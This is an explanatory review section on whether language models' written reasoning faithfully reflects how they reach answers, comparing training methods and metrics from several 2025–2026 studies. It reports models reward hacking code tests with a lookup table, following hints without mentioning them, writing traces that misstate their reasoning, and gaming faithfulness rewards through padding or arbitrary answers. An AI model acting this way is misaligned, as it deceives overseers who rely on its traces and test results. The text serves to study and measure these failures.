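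*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) therefore recommends checking traces against the model's internals before relying on them as explanations. The most direct check is circuit tracing, which maps how internal features combine to produce an output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of computation for long traces, and reasoning traces are often very long. In Han and colleagues' normal runs, one 7-billion-parameter model averaged 13,403 tokens per coding problem.

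## How training changes the faithfulness of reasoning

Because RLVR rewards only the final answer, it doesn't directly reward a model for using the reasoning it writes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) tested whether models come to rely on their reasoning traces anyway.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

The causal importance of reasoning is how much a model's answer shifts when its trace is shorter. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after each token and force the model to answer. They record p_k, the probability that the model now gives the answer it gave after the full trace, and compare it with the probability p_T after all T tokens:

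causal importance = (1/T) Σ_k JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a model is answering the earlier question about a short program, where the answer is 13. If its trace is cut during the first three quarters, it would give 13 with probability 0.1. If the trace is cut after the model has written that r is 3, the probability is 0.9. With base-2 logarithms, each early cut contributes 0.53 and each late cut contributes 0, so the causal importance is 0.40. A model that remembers the answer and would give it with probability 0.9 from the first word scores 0, even if its trace looks good.

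Reasoning is sufficient if a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. To test this, a program deletes the model's answer from the trace. GPT-4o-mini then works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it, and the trace scores 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. A low score means the trace leaves out something the reader needs. A high score is weaker evidence that the trace is complete, because it may still skip steps. The published formula also doesn't require the reader's answer to match the model's.

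### Results on 40 kinds of puzzle

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and grade. The tasks include rotating a grid of numbers, small sudokus and simple equations, but no causal questions. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model had nearly settled on its answer before it wrote anything.

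Many of these traces had shrunk to vague plans. For a small sudoku, the trace contained a repetition of the rules and a plan to deduce the missing numbers, but no deductions. In a separate run with Llama-3.2-3B, the trace for one type of logic puzzle ended up as "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately, to test whether the traces helped. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. Where at least one measure was high, they were 18 points more accurate. A low score therefore often means that the task doesn't require written reasoning, because the network can solve it internally.

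Causal importance and sufficiency rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while the 7-billion-parameter model ended with higher sufficiency on more tasks. On the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, RLVR raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 11% to 56%, its causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and its sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

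These scores can miss faulty reasoning, as one of the published MATH solutions shows. The question asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A reader could recover the right answer from this trace even though the reasoning is wrong. The model may have fitted the steps to an answer it already had.

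### Worked solutions and added rewards

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to add a small amount of SFT before RLVR, on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote worked solutions, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning in them but not on the final answers. The table shows approximate scores after RLVR.

| Worked solutions used first | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
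|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy ended at about 30% without worked solutions and at roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets, which suggests that the new traces were useful. Both measures also kept rising during RLVR. In the RFEval comparisons described earlier, however, adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered faithfulness scores. The two findings are compatible because causal importance concerns the model's own text, while RFEval concerns its response to a planted argument.

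The second remedy needs no teacher. It adds one of the two measures to the reward:

reward = correctness + sufficiency

reward = correctness + causal importance

Each version raised the measure it rewarded and usually the other too, while final accuracy stayed about the same. Three more runs with a slightly smaller weight on causal importance ended at similar accuracy, although ordinary RLVR improved faster at first. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks where the model's initial accuracy was near zero. They also reward some wrong answers. With equal weights, a wrong answer with a sufficient trace receives as much reward as a right answer with an insufficient one.

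### Causal fine-tuning and planted arguments

Training on causal questions might improve faithfulness more broadly, since every worked solution shows how a conclusion depends on its premises. Dai and colleagues tested this with RFEval on the models they fine-tuned on UniCo. The table gives the share of faithful outputs before and after training, from a single run.

| Model | Medical | Legal | Tables |
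|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2% → 94.6% | 75.0% → 87.1% | 77.0% → 92.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% → 90.5% | 85.2% → 88.9% | 82.1% → 92.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 71.0% → 81.6% | 56.4% → 67.5% | 75.9% → 88.0% |

The average gain is 20.2 points, but more than half of it comes from the two Qwen models on medical questions. The other seven results improved by 10.7 points on average. For Qwen3-4B on medical questions, the main change was in consistency after the planted argument, where the share of outputs that failed fell from 64.1% to 3.0%.

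Every argument planted in RFEval supports a wrong answer. A model that rejects the argument and keeps its normal answer fails for lack of causal influence, but only 2.3% of the trained Qwen3-4B's medical outputs failed for that reason. In the 94.6% that counted as faithful, the model's reasoning or answer had moved away from its normal one. If the model normally got 70% of these questions right, then at least 65% of all the questions were ones it normally got right but where a false argument changed its reasoning or answer. This looks much more like readily following inserted text than reasoning carefully.

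Olmo's result on medical questions is even harder to read as an improvement. Its inconsistency after the planted argument stayed at about 17%, and nearly all of the gain came from a fall in missing causal influence, from 11.4% to 1.0%. Training may therefore have made Olmo worse at catching errors. Qwen3-8B may have become better at catching them, since its rate of missing causal influence on the same questions rose from 2.0% to 6.3%.

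Still, some of the gain in consistency seems real. In one legal question, a videographer charges an extra $5,000 for special equipment, and the planted argument supports option B, that an oral agreement could supplement the written contract. The untrained Qwen3-4B gave reasons that supported B but chose C. The trained model chose B, so its answer matched its reasoning. Dai and colleagues call B correct, although RFEval's planted arguments are meant to support wrong answers.

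It's also unclear whether the causal content of the training was responsible. Other causal data sets also raised the scores on average, though less consistently, but Dai and colleagues didn't compare them with worked solutions to non-causal problems. To answer UniCo's questions, a model must accept an invented world as given, which may have made it readier to accept other text. Planting sound arguments as well as flawed ones would help to settle this, because a careful reasoner should follow only the sound ones, while a credulous one would follow both.

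### Blocking the path around the trace

Other researchers train the link from trace to answer directly. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, do this with a form of counterfactual pair. They fine-tune a model on four kinds of example:

| Question | Trace | Answer to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| Original | Altered, leading to a different answer | The different answer |
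| With a misleading hint | Original | Original |
| Removed | Original | Original |

In the program example, an altered trace might give r as 4, and the model would have to answer 14. The second row teaches the model to change its answer when the reasoning changes, and the last two rows teach it to keep its answer when only the question changes. Only the first row trains the model to write reasoning, so it doesn't practise producing the altered traces.

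When the trained model answers a question, CASE also blocks attention, the mechanism through which a token takes in information from earlier tokens, between the answer and the question. The model can therefore use the question while it writes its trace, but not directly when it gives its answer. In multiple-choice questions, the model can still see the options when it answers.

Wang and colleagues combined four faithfulness tests into one score and found that CASE beat the best rival method by an average of 37% across three models and four data sets. Average accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 74.8% for the strongest rivals. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, separate the effect of training from that of the attention block:

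| Version | Accuracy | Answer changes if dots replace the trace | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2% | 4.2% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 0.217 |
| Attention block only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.646 |

Most of the improvement comes from blocking the model's view of the question rather than from the training. This is unsurprising, because a model that can't see the question has little information left when dots replace its trace. The original model rarely changed its answer when dots replaced its trace, yet it was just as accurate when it couldn't see the question and had to answer from the trace. Its reasoning already contained enough to answer the question, although the model hadn't needed it.

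The block does not guarantee that the visible words produce the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal states at each word of the trace still carry information from the question. On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, where the statement to judge stays visible, results on one of the four tests got worse. When given the same trace with a different question, Llama changed its answer 48% of the time, up from 38% before CASE.

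Jia and colleagues keep the questions and the reward of ordinary reinforcement learning and change only how the model learns from its attempts. They tried four versions:

- **Update mask:** block attention from the answer to the prompt while calculating the update.
- **Gradient mask:** leave the calculation alone, but stop the update from strengthening that direct path.
- **CoT Gradient:** let only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's parameters.
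- **FACT:** disturb the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly works less well.

In the first experiment, Gemma 3 1B solved arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to follow the hint, usually without mentioning it. All four changes substantially raised the share of traces that mentioned the hint, and CoT Gradient also led to more correct answers when the hint was wrong.

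In the second experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained to repair code. It learned to pass the visible tests by listing their expected outputs in a lookup table, and it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. None of the changes prevented this. The traces almost never revealed the lookup table after ordinary training, but CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made them reveal it much more often.

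The benefit also carried over when Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems without hints and then tested it with wrong hints. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. During ordinary training, the model became less likely to mention a hint it followed. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of the traces that followed a hint ended up referring to it at least implicitly.

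For the arithmetic problems, though, a trace counts as mentioning the hint if it contains the hint's value. If the hint is 42 and the model invents a calculation that ends in 42, that is a mention, even though a reader would learn nothing about the hint's influence. Jia and colleagues therefore also changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the trace. After CoT Gradient and the two masks, the answer generally depended at least as much on the value in the trace as on the one in the prompt. This is better evidence than a mention that the model used the written text to reach its answer.

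### Rewarding influence

*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CE-PO, which adds a measure of influence to the reward. CE-PO calculates how sensitive the probability of one part of the output is to tiny changes in the internal representation of an earlier part of the text. It scores the links from prompt to trace, from trace to answer, and directly from prompt to answer. To remove sensitivity to superficial features such as length, it shuffles the words of the earlier part, repeats the calculation, and subtracts the kinds of influence that remain. In the main experiments, similarity between the model's answer and a reference answer has a weight of 0.7, and each link score has a weight of 0.1.

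Llama-3-8B averaged 43.6% accuracy on four reasoning tests before training, 43.8% after GRPO with the similarity reward alone, and 49.4% with CE-PO. On one of the tests, CLadder, every result in the main comparison was below the 50% expected from guessing. The marking was strict and output length was limited, so the gains on CLadder may partly reflect clearer or shorter answers.

The link scores are also a questionable measure of faithfulness. CE-PO rewards direct influence from prompt to answer, the same path that CASE blocks. Its scores measure how concentrated an influence is, but not how strong it is. An influence with strengths of 3 and 1 in two directions scores 9/10, and so does one with strengths of 0.003 and 0.001. A trace that barely affects the answer can therefore score as high as one that determines it. Wang and colleagues found that right answers had higher link scores than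 wrong ones, but this connects the scores with accuracy, not with faithfulness.

*Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces group causal counterfactual policy optimization, which rewards individual reasoning steps because ordinary rewards treat a lucky guess much like a sound solution. The model marks each step of its solution, and the method slightly disturbs the model's internal state at the end of the step. The step gets a higher reward if the predicted answer stays the same and the internal state keeps its strength. The method combines these rewards with the usual one for a correct answer. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 68.6% on six maths tests before training, 69.6% after ordinary GRPO and 71.8% with this method.

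These results concern accuracy, and the reward could even reduce faithfulness. If a model's answer is already fixed, disturbing a later step won't change it, so the step counts as stable even though it would have almost no causal importance on Yu and colleagues' measure. Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that disturbances change only irrelevant features, which is hard to check for random changes inside a network.

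Hase and Potts (2026) instead use counterfactual simulation training, which, as Jia and colleagues describe it, rewards a trace if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict how the first model would respond to altered versions of the question. In the earlier drug example, the model might write in its trace that the recovery rates can't show harm because doctors chose who got the drug. The simulator should then predict a different answer for a version in which a coin toss decided who got it. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, the trace misrepresents what the answer depends on. This reward comes closest to testing an explanation as a causal claim about the model, but it covers only the alterations that researchers include. The simulator may also predict the answer without help from the trace, by solving the altered question itself.

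### When the measure becomes the reward

When a measure of faithfulness is used as a reward, training can raise the score without making the reasoning more faithful. In the CE-PO experiments, for example, removing the correction based on shuffled words made Qwen3-4B's outputs grow to nearly the 2,048-token limit, because longer text raised the influence scores. Leaving out any one of the three link scores also made training fail, and Llama-3-8B's average accuracy fell to between 28% and 32%, well below its level before training.

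Padding can also raise causal importance. Suppose a trace has 100 tokens and the probability of the model's answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through. The trace's causal importance is 0.27. Adding 50 empty words at the beginning raises this to 0.35, because a larger share of the cuts comes before the decisive step. In Yu and colleagues' results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, trace length correlated with causal importance at 0.7. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because real calculations also make traces longer.

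A model could also score well by choosing an arbitrary answer at the end of its trace, since nobody can predict such an answer from the earlier text. One published trace from the model rewarded for causal importance appears to be an example. The task is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The trace contains two lists of about 20 unexplained numbers each and then gives the answer as 557, which is in neither list and is far too large for the length of the string. The reward for correct answers discourages arbitrary ones, but it has little effect on tasks the model almost never solves.

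A model can also game sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so that the reader no longer needs the original. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question, and the scores still improved. They also found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the traces. Rewarding one measure usually raised the other, which is further evidence against simple gaming, since a trick that works for one need not work for both.

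However, neither measure tests whether the steps are true. A trace can have concrete steps and a definite result even when the result doesn't follow from the steps. In another published trace, the model converts 102,202,527 to binary and counts the ones. It writes a string that contains 8 ones, says there are 16, and doesn't mention the mismatch. The correct binary form has 17.

Jia and colleagues' method is less exposed to gaming because it doesn't reward the model for a faithfulness score. When a method does, researchers should judge its results with a test that wasn't used in training.

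### Causal questions after reinforcement learning

None of these studies trained a model with RLVR on causal data and then measured how faithful its reasoning was on causal questions. Dai and colleagues trained on causal questions, but they used SFT and tested faithfulness on medical, legal and table questions. The closest result comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues, whose training data included questions about causes and hypothetical situations. When they rewarded Llama-3-8B only for similarity to the reference answers, similarity rose but the scores for all three links fell sharply. This is weak evidence about RLVR, because the reward didn't check whether answers were correct and the link scores may not measure faithfulness.

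The experiments by Lu and colleagues on invented causal worlds provide indirect evidence. Their 7-billion-parameter model did far better on the harder intervention questions after RLVR with written reasoning than after SFT to answer immediately, while the two versions did about equally well on the simplest ones. The versions also differed in training method, but such a large gap suggests that the model relies on the written steps for hard causal questions and may not need them for easy ones. Their 3-billion-parameter model mostly stopped calculating after RLVR, much as Qwen2.5-3B did on many of the puzzles.

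A more direct test would be easy to build, because a program can compute which answer should follow from an altered step. In one of Lu and colleagues' worlds, the probability that v4 = 1 after observing v8 = 0 is 0.945, which leads to an answer of 0.31. Researchers could change 0.945 in the model's trace to 0.49, the value for an intervention, and see whether the model then answers 0.41. They would also have to cut the trace off before this step to check whether the model can already produce the answer. If the model explicitly corrects 0.49 and answers 0.31, they should count that separately. Running the test before and after RLVR would show whether learning to answer causal questions also makes a model depend more on the reasoning it writes.
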